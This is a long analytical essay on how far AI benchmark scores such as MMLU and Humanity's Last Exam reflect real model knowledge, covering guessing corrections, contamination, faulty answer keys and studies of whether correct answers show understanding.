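Exam scores could still be meaningful even if they were closely linked to model size. Years of schooling predict people's exam results because people learn things at school, and a larger model may score higher because it has stored more knowledge. Kearns does show that the number of abilities researchers find depends on how they scale the scores. A single strong factor is therefore weak evidence that models have a single general ability, and even weaker evidence that it is the same one people have.

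To test measurement invariance directly, researchers would give the same questions to many people and many models, then compare each question's difficulty and discrimination in the two groups. They would need each model's answers to individual questions, which developers often don't publish. Jiang and colleagues have started OpenEval, a public collection of such answers, and have used this kind of data to examine 567 MMLU questions across 66 models. Researchers would also need a large group of people to answer those questions to find out which ones are hard for people and easy for models.

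## How far do question format, leaked questions and wrong answer keys distort the score?

The first step in Kane's chain of inferences is turning answers into a score, and even this step can introduce errors. A model can gain marks by guessing or by having seen the questions during training, and it can lose marks for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong.

### Guessing

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers on a four-option exam and guesses blindly on the rest, its score *p* will be

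*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Solving this for *k* gives the standard correction for guessing:

*k* = (4*p* − 1)/3

Correcting for guessing would lower a model's score from 90% to about 87%. The correction is larger for weaker models and smaller when questions have more options.

| Score | Share known, four options | Share known, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 22% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 70% | 60% | 67% |
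| 90% | 87% | 89% |

The formula is right only if the model either knows an answer or picks at random among all the options. Models, like people, often know enough to rule some options out. If a model knows 60% of the answers and can narrow the rest down to two options, it will score about 80%, and the formula will estimate that it knows 73%, with the extra 13 points coming from partial knowledge. Confident mistakes have the opposite effect. If the model knows 60% of the answers, confidently picks a wrong answer on another 20% and guesses on the remaining 20%, it will score 65%, and the formula will give 53%.

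Correcting for guessing can't change who is ahead when a model and a person take the same exam, because it lowers the higher score by less than the lower one. On GPQA Diamond, o1 led OpenAI's PhD holders by about 7 points, and the correction widens that lead to about 10. Guessing matters more when someone takes a score of 50% to mean that a model knows half the subject.

### Clues in the options

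A model may do better than blind guessing without knowing the subject, because question writers leave clues. They often write wrong options by altering the right one. Suppose the options are 12 mg, 120 mg, 12 g and 45 mg. Someone who hasn't read the question might choose 12 mg, because each of the others differs from it only in the number or the unit.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave models the answer options from several multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, without the questions. The models usually scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

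This shows that models can use a shortcut on these tests, but not that they do so when they can read the question. A student who can often spot the right option from its wording might still work out the answer properly. The models may also have needed knowledge to get some of the answers right. For example, four options that are all blood vessels in the neck suggest a question about neck surgery, and someone who knows anatomy could guess which vessel an examiner would ask about.

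Researchers can remove these clues by removing the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) filtered MMLU-Pro for questions that make sense without options and had models answer them in their own words. A second model then compared each response with the official answer. Its marks agreed with those of human graders much better than multiple-choice marks did, and several models changed places in the ranking. Format can therefore affect how models rank as well as their scores, presumably because some models make better use of the options than others.

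Models did better on the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the rest, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. These questions make up about a quarter of the exam and have at least five options each, so blind guessing could add at most 4.8 points to the overall score. That is more than GPT-4o's score of 2.7%. The exam's makers therefore warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero. Guessing matters far less for a model that scores above 50%.

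Free answers have problems too. A question may have several acceptable answers, and the model that marks them can make mistakes. Phan and colleagues use OpenAI's o3-mini to mark Humanity's Last Exam and say that a different marker could give slightly different results, for example by accepting a less precise number. Free answers also don't seem to keep an exam useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with fixed options or similar formats and 31 that required open-ended answers.

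### How questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where many exams are available in full. They may pick up a copy of the exam, a blog post or lecture notes that work through some of its questions, or a collection of practice questions partly copied from it. A few may include the exam on purpose to get a better score.

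A developer can search its own training data for long strings of words from the exam and delete the matches, though this misses paraphrased or translated questions. Outsiders usually can't see the data, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a question is on the web, whether a model does worse when they reword it, or whether the model can fill in missing parts of the text. With some models, they can also check whether the model gives each next word a suspiciously high probability.

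*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used the first three of these signs to look for leaked MMLU questions. It tested six models, all well behind today's best: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

#### Searching the web

Reddy M and Karmakar took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and entered the start of each one into a search engine. They counted a question as leaked if the top five results contained its correct answer word for word and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions had leaked. The rate was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 18.1%, and lowest in the humanities, at 10.3%.

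Results for single subjects are much less certain. The highest rate, 66.7% in philosophy, comes from six questions out of nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 88%.

The overall rate reasonably estimates how many questions are easy to find online, but a question can be online without being in a model's training data, or in the training data without being online. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that leaks raised MMLU scores by about 4 points, but they did not measure the gain. They multiplied a typical accuracy of 74% by the leak rate and then by 0.4. The 0.4 implies that models would have got only 44% of the leaked questions right without the leaks, and nothing in the experiment supports that figure.

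#### Rewording the questions

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite 100 other MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different words, and the other also replaced names with indirect descriptions. Both versions were meant to require the same knowledge as the original. The six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

Llama and Qwen each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. Memorised wording could explain the other models' lower scores, but so could mistakes in the rewriting or the extra step of working out what an indirect description refers to. Reddy M and Karmakar did not test the rewritten questions on people, which would have shown whether they were harder.

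The size of the drop is also in doubt. The drop from original to indirect versions is 7.0 points when the researchers average the results by model, but 11.5 points when they average the same results by subject. The gap arises because the average for the original questions is 61.5% by model and 66.0% by subject. With roughly equal numbers of questions per subject, these two averages should be nearly the same.

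Scores fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each. Reddy M and Karmakar say this matches the pattern of leaks on the web, but they link law to the high leak rate in accounting and ethics to the high rate in philosophy. Their list of the 15 subjects with the highest leak rates doesn't include professional law or moral scenarios, the law and ethics subjects they reworded.

#### Filling in missing text

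Finally, the researchers tested whether models could reconstruct parts of the original 513 questions. They hid one wrong option, told the model which answer was correct, and asked for the hidden text. On average, the models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time and got at least half the words 45.8% of the time. In a separate test, they removed the longest important word from the question, and the models supplied it 47.4% of the time. The researchers counted a question as leaked if a model got at least half the words of the hidden option or the exact missing word. For the average model, 72.5% of the questions counted as leaked.

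Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that models have memorised most of the questions, but they compare the models with a program that picks words at random. A model that had never seen MMLU would also beat that program by far. For example, anyone who knows medicine can fill the gap in "low blood calcium after ___ surgery" without having seen the question. Wrong options can be predictable too. If three of the options are "true, true", "true, false" and "false, true", the fourth is obviously "false, false". To find out how much of the result comes from memorisation, they would need to run the same test on similar questions written after the models' training ended.

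DeepSeek-R1 reproduced at least half the words of the hidden option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model, but never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. In the rewording experiment, it got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute these results to "distributed memorization", in which a model stores the gist of the questions without their wording. A marking problem seems likelier, because DeepSeek-R1 writes out long chains of reasoning. A program that failed to find the final answer in them would record no exact matches, while a long response could easily contain half the words of an option by chance.

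#### How much leaks could matter

Suppose a model scores 90%, and it got every leaked question right from memory. If 13.8% of the questions had leaked, the model got 76.2 of its 90 points from the other 86.2% of the exam, so its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen was

(90 − 13.8) / 86.2 ≈ 88%

Leaks would then have added less than 2 points. If 72.5% of the questions had leaked, as the gap-filling test suggests when taken at face value, the model's accuracy on the rest would be only 64%, and leaks would have added 26 points. The web search is the better guide to MMLU's leak rate, because a model can fill gaps from ordinary knowledge without having seen the question. But the search could miss leaks in sources that the search engine didn't return.

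Rebuilding an exam with fresh questions is a more direct way to check for leaks. Reddy M and Karmakar cite MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to exclude leaked material. Models scored lower on it than on the original and ranked in a different order, though some of the drop could be because the new questions are harder.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private exams did not saturate more slowly than public ones, which suggests that leaks are not the main reason leading models end up with nearly identical high scores. But their sample of private exams was very small, and their index measures how close together the top scores are, not how high. Leaks could therefore have raised scores on the public exams without showing up in the comparison.

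Akhtar and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to a fixed kind of test leads developers to optimise for it even when no questions leak. A developer who trains a model on thousands of bar exam questions will probably raise its score on a secret bar exam, even though the model can't have memorised the answers.

Developers have had access to the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam since its release, so the exam's makers list models released afterwards separately. They also removed questions that were easy to look up. To find these, they checked by hand each question that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it. The makers keep a private set of questions, which they describe as equal to the public set in quality and difficulty. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets could show how much leaks matter. If a model scored 55% on the public questions and 45% on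 the private ones, leaks would be a likely explanation. But the official ranking doesn't include scores on the private set, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

### Wrong answers in MMLU's key

A question has an answer key error if its official answer is wrong, or if it has several right options or none. Gema and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU questions by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* and published a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, including unclear questions, and found that virology was especially badly affected.

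Exams written for people also have wrong answer keys. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 15 models a set of statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. In a 2011 exam for American high school students, two of the 25 official answers were wrong, so a student who answered every question correctly would have scored 92%.

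By the same reasoning, if 6.5% of MMLU's official answers are wrong, someone who always gives the true answer scores 93.5%. A higher score requires matching some of the wrong answers. For example, a model that scores 96% must have matched at least 2.5 of the 6.5 wrong answers in every hundred questions, or about 38% of them. It may have learned them from a leaked key, or picked up the same misconception as the question's author, perhaps from the same textbook.

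The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because not every flawed question has a wrong official answer. Suppose half of the flawed questions do, and the other half have two right options, only one of which gets the mark. An expert would pick the credited option by luck on about half of that second group, and would score about 95% overall.

Wrong answer keys do not favour a person or a model if both answer the same questions. But the 89.8% estimate for human experts did not come from testing them on MMLU. If the mistakes arose when students copied the questions into MMLU, and 6.5% of the official answers are wrong, those experts would score about 84% on MMLU. Gemini Ultra's lead would then be 6 points instead of 0.2. Leaked questions, which help only the model, could account for some of that lead.

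### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was especially likely to collect questions with wrong official answers because its makers kept only questions that models had failed. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had a wrong official answer, and the models were marked wrong on all 3,500. Those questions would then make up 27% of the 13,000 that went on to human reviewers.

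The reviewers were poorly placed to catch every wrong answer. Phan and colleagues did not expect them to verify an official solution if that would take more than five minutes, although many of these problems would take a specialist much longer.

FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, used human experts and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

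In response, Phan and colleagues reported their own review, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25%, fairly close to FutureHouse's 29%, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the disagreement between the two reviews is therefore about when to count an answer as disputed.

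Counting every disagreement with the answer key as an error overstates the number of errors, because reviewers make mistakes too. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, independently of one another, about 14% of correct answers will get at least one rejection. But reviewers who spend too little time on a question may accept a wrong answer.

The makers have since released HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to corrections. In the September 2026 update, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. They describe HLE-Rolling as a replacement for the original exam once models reach its "noise ceiling", the score above which mistakes in the exam make results largely meaningless.

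### Repairing the exam

For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. Experts checked each question, its official answer and its explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Experts then tried to repair the flawed questions without changing what they tested.

They verified 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Only 27% of the exam passed unchanged, but the share of official answers that are wrong is smaller than the remaining 73%, because many of the repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

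"Uncertain" means that the team could not tell whether a question was valid. The reviewers tried to repair questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they could check the results more reliably. Most questions in engineering and the humanities that failed the first check therefore remained uncertain, so the label reflects the limits of the reviewers' expertise as much as the quality of the questions.

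Of the 1,832 questions that did not pass unchanged, most had sound question texts, but only about half had sound official answers. Reviewers judged 37% of these official answers wrong in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. The explanations were worse, with more bad than good.

The type of defect varied by subject. Each percentage in the table is a share of the defects found in that part of the repaired questions, not of all the questions.

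| Subject | Most common defect in the question | Defective answers that were simply incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Notation or formatting (40%) | 89% |
| Physics | Ambiguous or contradictory wording (57%) | 80% |
| Chemistry | Notation or formatting (57%) | 71% |
| Biology and medicine | Factual mistake (33%) | 97% |
| Computer science | Notation or formatting (95%) | 78% |

Other faulty answers were incomplete or vague, or had errors in symbols or units. One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The official answer for the location of the damage was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, but the correct answer was the midbrain, where that nerve starts. A chemistry question used incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions.

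### What the repairs did to scores

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. They summarise the average gain as 7 to 10 points, though their detailed results range from about 8 to 12.

| Model | Original exam | After repairs | Flawed questions, before | Flawed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
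| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose text or official answer the team changed. If scores changed only on those questions, their share of the exam is a model's overall gain divided by its gain on those questions. For GPT-5.2, that is 9.95 divided by 38.04, or 26%, and for the other models it is between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of the text-only questions had a repairable fault that could affect scores, far fewer than the 46% of the exam that the team lists as repaired.

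By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the other questions right, compared with 52% of the repaired ones. The repaired questions were therefore easier than the rest, as one would expect if many of them had passed the difficulty filter only because of a mistake.

The repairs separated two models that had tied but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. They also narrowed some of the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 7 points to 5. The original exam was therefore more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how much each one knew.

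Some of the gain may come from how the team made the repairs. Models suggested corrections, and the experts who made the final decisions may have been too willing to accept answers on which the models agreed. That would make the new key too favourable to models in general. There is no obvious sign that it favours Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which gained less than most of the others.

These results also suggest a rough ceiling for scores on Humanity's Last Exam. If the official answer is wrong wherever Phan and colleagues' experts disagreed with it, someone who knew everything would score about 85%. If that person missed every question that Zhai and colleagues repaired, the score would be about 74%. The second assumption is probably too harsh, because the models got some of those questions right, but errors among the 689 uncertain questions could lower either figure. Both figures are above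 the top score on the official ranking, 54.8%, but below the 95% that experts would need to lead it by 40 points.

### How the distortions combine

Guessing, clues in the options and leaks raise scores, while wrong keys lower them. For a model that scores 90% on MMLU, the corrections look like this:

| Correction | Estimated share of answers known |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Guessing | 87% |
| Guessing, with 6.5% of keys wrong | 95% |
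| Guessing, with 6.5% of keys wrong and 13.8% of questions leaked | 93% |
| Guessing, with 6.5% of keys wrong and 72.5% of questions leaked | 56% |

The last two rows assume that the model answered every leaked question from memory, and none of the rows accounts for clues in the answer options. At the more plausible leak rate, the distortions nearly cancel out, so the 90% score is close to the share of the exam material that the model knows. On Humanity's Last Exam, wrong keys and faulty questions lowered the tested models' scores by about 8 to 12 points, but the effect of leaks is unknown.

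The distortions are less likely to cancel out within a single subject. MMLU's virology questions have far more errors than those in most other subjects, and the share of leaked questions also seems to vary by subject. A model could therefore score below virologists because of errors in the answer key and still score above philosophers because it had already seen the philosophy questions.

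## Do right answers show that a model understands the subject?

Suppose a model correctly defines a haiku as a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. If it understands the definition, it should also be able to write a haiku about any subject, explain why another poem isn't one, notice when someone misuses the word, and judge the same poem the same way every time. An exam question tests at most one of these abilities. Examiners usually assume that a person who has one of them has the rest, but they would need evidence to assume the same of a model.

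### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways, though countless misunderstandings are possible in principle. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can find the mistake with a single question.

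Mancoridis and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation *c*. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions, *S*, for which the following holds for every interpretation *f* that people actually have:

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

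In other words, a person who gets the whole keystone right must understand the concept.

For example, suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: the correct one, one with eight syllables in the middle line instead of seven, and "any poem with three lines". An examiner asks them whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. Only people with the correct idea will say no, so this question is a keystone. But language models process text in pieces of words, and a model might count those pieces instead of syllables. It would probably still give the correct answer for this poem, but then reject many real haiku.

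Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real villages. A model has it if it answers the keystone correctly but misinterprets the concept. An exam written for people can therefore show that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This requirement is a form of measurement invariance.

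The argument is sound, but a real keystone is hard to find. Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition as the keystone in their main experiment. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people.

### Defining a concept and using it

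The experiment covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025 and 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choices), and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then had to use each concept in three ways:

- **Classify:** decide whether an example fits the concept.
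- **Generate:** write an example that meets certain conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The table shows how often each model failed with concepts it had defined correctly.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
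| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report an overall error rate of 55% for classification, which is twice the share of answers that were wrong. They doubled it so that 100% would mean no better than tossing a coin. The table gives the actual share of wrong answers. The LessWrong post correctly describes the doubling as confusing, but its corrected table halves all three columns, although the paper doubled only the first.

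In one example, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to use the scheme, it failed to produce a rhyme, but it then correctly answered that its words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

They did not test people on the tasks, however, so nobody knows how often someone who can define these concepts would fail to use them. They give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would be unlikely to make, but they selected those examples to show this. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time, which seems plausible for haiku but much less certain for game theory.

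Some of the generation tasks are also hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One requires a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse), and sometimes no number may be repeated. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still fail this task. Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude passed all of those on psychological biases.

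The classification results also depend on the material. For psychological biases, models judged Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and the answer key was the majority opinion of three experts. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these judgements wrong, compared with 9% in game theory, where answers are much more clear-cut. Some of its mistakes on the Reddit posts may have been reasonable disagreements with the experts.

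To answer the objection that one correct definition is too weak a test of understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring several correct classifications. This only modestly improved the models' results on further questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got all ten further questions right, which a model that answers 90% of such questions correctly would do only about 35% of the time.

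#### Does the model agree with itself?

A model might have an unusual but consistent idea of a concept, or it might have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each one was an example of the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. The models trained to reason step by step did much better, with DeepSeek-R1 at 2% and o3-mini under 2%.

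A second test started from MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions, answered them and later marked its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote and correctly answered one about third cousins, but rejected that answer when marking it. On average, the models' marks were wrong 31% of the time by the test's standard. Reasoning models had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 had an error rate of 25%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length before answering.

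Mancoridis and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because a model can make a mistake and then approve it. But the method can also overcount failures. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had each model add a subtle mistake to its answers. If an answer was still correct after this change and the model later marked it as correct, the test would count that accurate mark as a failure of understanding.

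The study is good evidence that models from early 2025 could often define concepts they could not reliably use. Its failure rates can't be applied to models from late 2026, which are far more capable.

### "None of the other answers"

Another way to test understanding is to change a familiar question so that a remembered answer no longer works. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

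| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 points |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o share a row because the paper's text and its results table disagree about which drop belongs to which model.

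Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. But the original question lets a test-taker compare the options and choose the best one, while the altered question requires enough confidence to reject every remaining option. Suppose a doctor judges three remaining options one at a time and has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting each. The doctor will reject all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), yet might almost always recognise the right answer if it were there.

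For 32 of the 100 altered questions, the clinician did not confirm "None of the other answers" as correct, perhaps because the second-best option was now defensible. Doctors did not take the altered exam, so the study can't show how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty. It also can't rule out contamination, since a model that had memorised the original answer would also do worse once that answer was removed.

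The two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four lost at least 26. Added difficulty alone can't easily explain this variation, because all six models answered the same questions. Llama's fall to 43% suggests it often relied on recognising an answer. With only 68 questions, the individual figures are imprecise, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could plausibly be from 3 to 19 points.

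A later study in *JAMA Network Open* tested 21 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 29 standardised cases, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that all of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had the full information, but did consistently poorly at earlier steps such as listing the possible diagnoses. A good doctor can do both, but for these models the final diagnosis was a poor guide to how well they handled the earlier steps.

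### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of very simple questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

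The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once. The main score is much stricter. A family counts only if the model answers all four of its prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in a row (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By this measure, the five averaged 85.8%. Of the 18 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest scored 18.6%.

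Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 answers spoils the result. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. If its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families:

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

The model got every answer right in 92.4% of the families, so its mistakes were concentrated in a few. About 2.2% of its answers were wrong, and they all fell in the remaining 7.6% of families, where it got roughly 29% of the answers wrong. It could solve the questions in those families, but not reliably.

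Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, below the five best models. The selection of questions should have favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly and at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries. Nobody seems to have measured how often a person gets a whole family of questions right 16 times, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%.

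The exam also tests visual perception more than knowledge. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 79 of the 136 families include images. Visual errors account for 73% of all wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions, directions or paths and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, so these mistakes seem to arise mainly in perceiving the picture. A model that makes them may still know the subject well.

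### When a mistake is not ignorance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student who understands a topic can still fail a question because its wording is unfamiliar. A single wrong answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, especially if it gets the same question right on another attempt, as the leading models did in Humanity's First Exam.

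This distinction also allows another interpretation of GPT-4o's failed rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues see incoherence in a model that can explain a rhyme scheme and recognise a bad rhyme but not produce a good one. However, a person who did the same might understand rhyme but be bad at writing poetry. The failure would be stronger evidence that GPT-4o doesn't understand rhyme if the model also misjudged other people's rhymes, or if it kept failing when the task was made as easy as possible.

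Some wrong answers even contain evidence of understanding. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave reasoning models a psychological test called "strange stories", which asks why characters say what they do. The models were nearly perfect, and GPT-5 answered and justified every question correctly. In one of the rare mistakes, two models misinterpreted a father's remark about a messy kitchen. Both considered sarcasm but decided that he had seen only the part that was already clean. Their explanation still took account of what he could see and what he might have meant.

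The strongest evidence for understanding comes from tasks that a model can't solve by remembering an answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. They described invented languages to several models, with rules that required going against those patterns, and gave no examples of the correct output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, most models followed most of the rules, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

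One of these models was GPT-4o, which had failed more than a third of the generation and editing tasks in the potemkin study. The two results are compatible because the potemkin study measured how often models fail, while Zimmerman and colleagues set out to show that models can sometimes work from the meaning of an instruction. They don't claim that this amounts to human understanding, and a few clear successes are enough to support their conclusion.

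More recent models have produced original mathematical proofs that they could not have memorised, so it is no longer plausible that right answers from the best models generally come from recall alone. But a proof in one field doesn't show that the model can use every concept it defines in another. Someone who wants to rely on a model in contract law, for example, still needs to know how often it applies the concepts of contract law correctly, and a score on questions that mostly test whether it recognises those concepts may overstate how often it does.

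## How many facts can a model recall, and does it know when it does not know?

Most exam questions require both knowledge and reasoning. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, on the weakening of metal under repeated loads (metal fatigue), requires a formula called Basquin's law, some calculation, and a conventional figure for the number of loads. The official answer assumes 10 million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that remembered 1 million would be marked wrong even if it reasoned well.

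A total score can't show whether a model lacked the facts or reasoned badly. Suppose each question needs two facts and one piece of reasoning. A model that recalls each fact 90% of the time and reasons correctly 80% of the time will get about 65% of the questions right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). A model that reasons perfectly but recalls each fact 80% of the time will get 64%. An examiner could tell the two models apart by supplying the facts and asking only for the conclusion, or by asking only for the facts. An easier method is to sort existing questions by what they mainly require.

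### Knowledge and reasoning in HLE-Diamond

Half of HLE-Diamond's questions mainly test reasoning and the other half mainly test knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half. On the knowledge half, Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, which accounts for all of Claude's overall lead of 68% to 64%.

With 500 questions in each half, chance can't explain gaps of 20 and 28 points. But the gaps don't prove that these models reason better than they remember, because nobody has shown that the two halves are equally hard. Models have become much better at reasoning since the makers of the original exam filtered its questions, so many of the reasoning questions may now be easy for them, while questions about obscure facts are still hard. Specialists' scores on both halves would help show whether the knowledge questions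 are unusually hard.

Subject labels seem to separate abilities less well. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to the text-only multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns in those answers. After the analysis allowed for a single general factor, questions from the same subject were hardly more closely related than questions from different subjects. The paper calls this factor general reasoning, but a model that had memorised more of everything could produce the same pattern.

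### Testing recall directly

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 factual questions, each with one short answer, such as a name or a date. Jason Wei and colleagues, who describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, selected questions that OpenAI's own models sometimes got wrong. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly. In 2025, researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions with fewer duplicates, fewer errors in the answer key and a better balance of topics. That November, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on it.

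Many of SimpleQA's questions are trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is designed to test facts that people need at work. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These fields account for 44% of US wages. An automated system drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with a point of contract law by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020.

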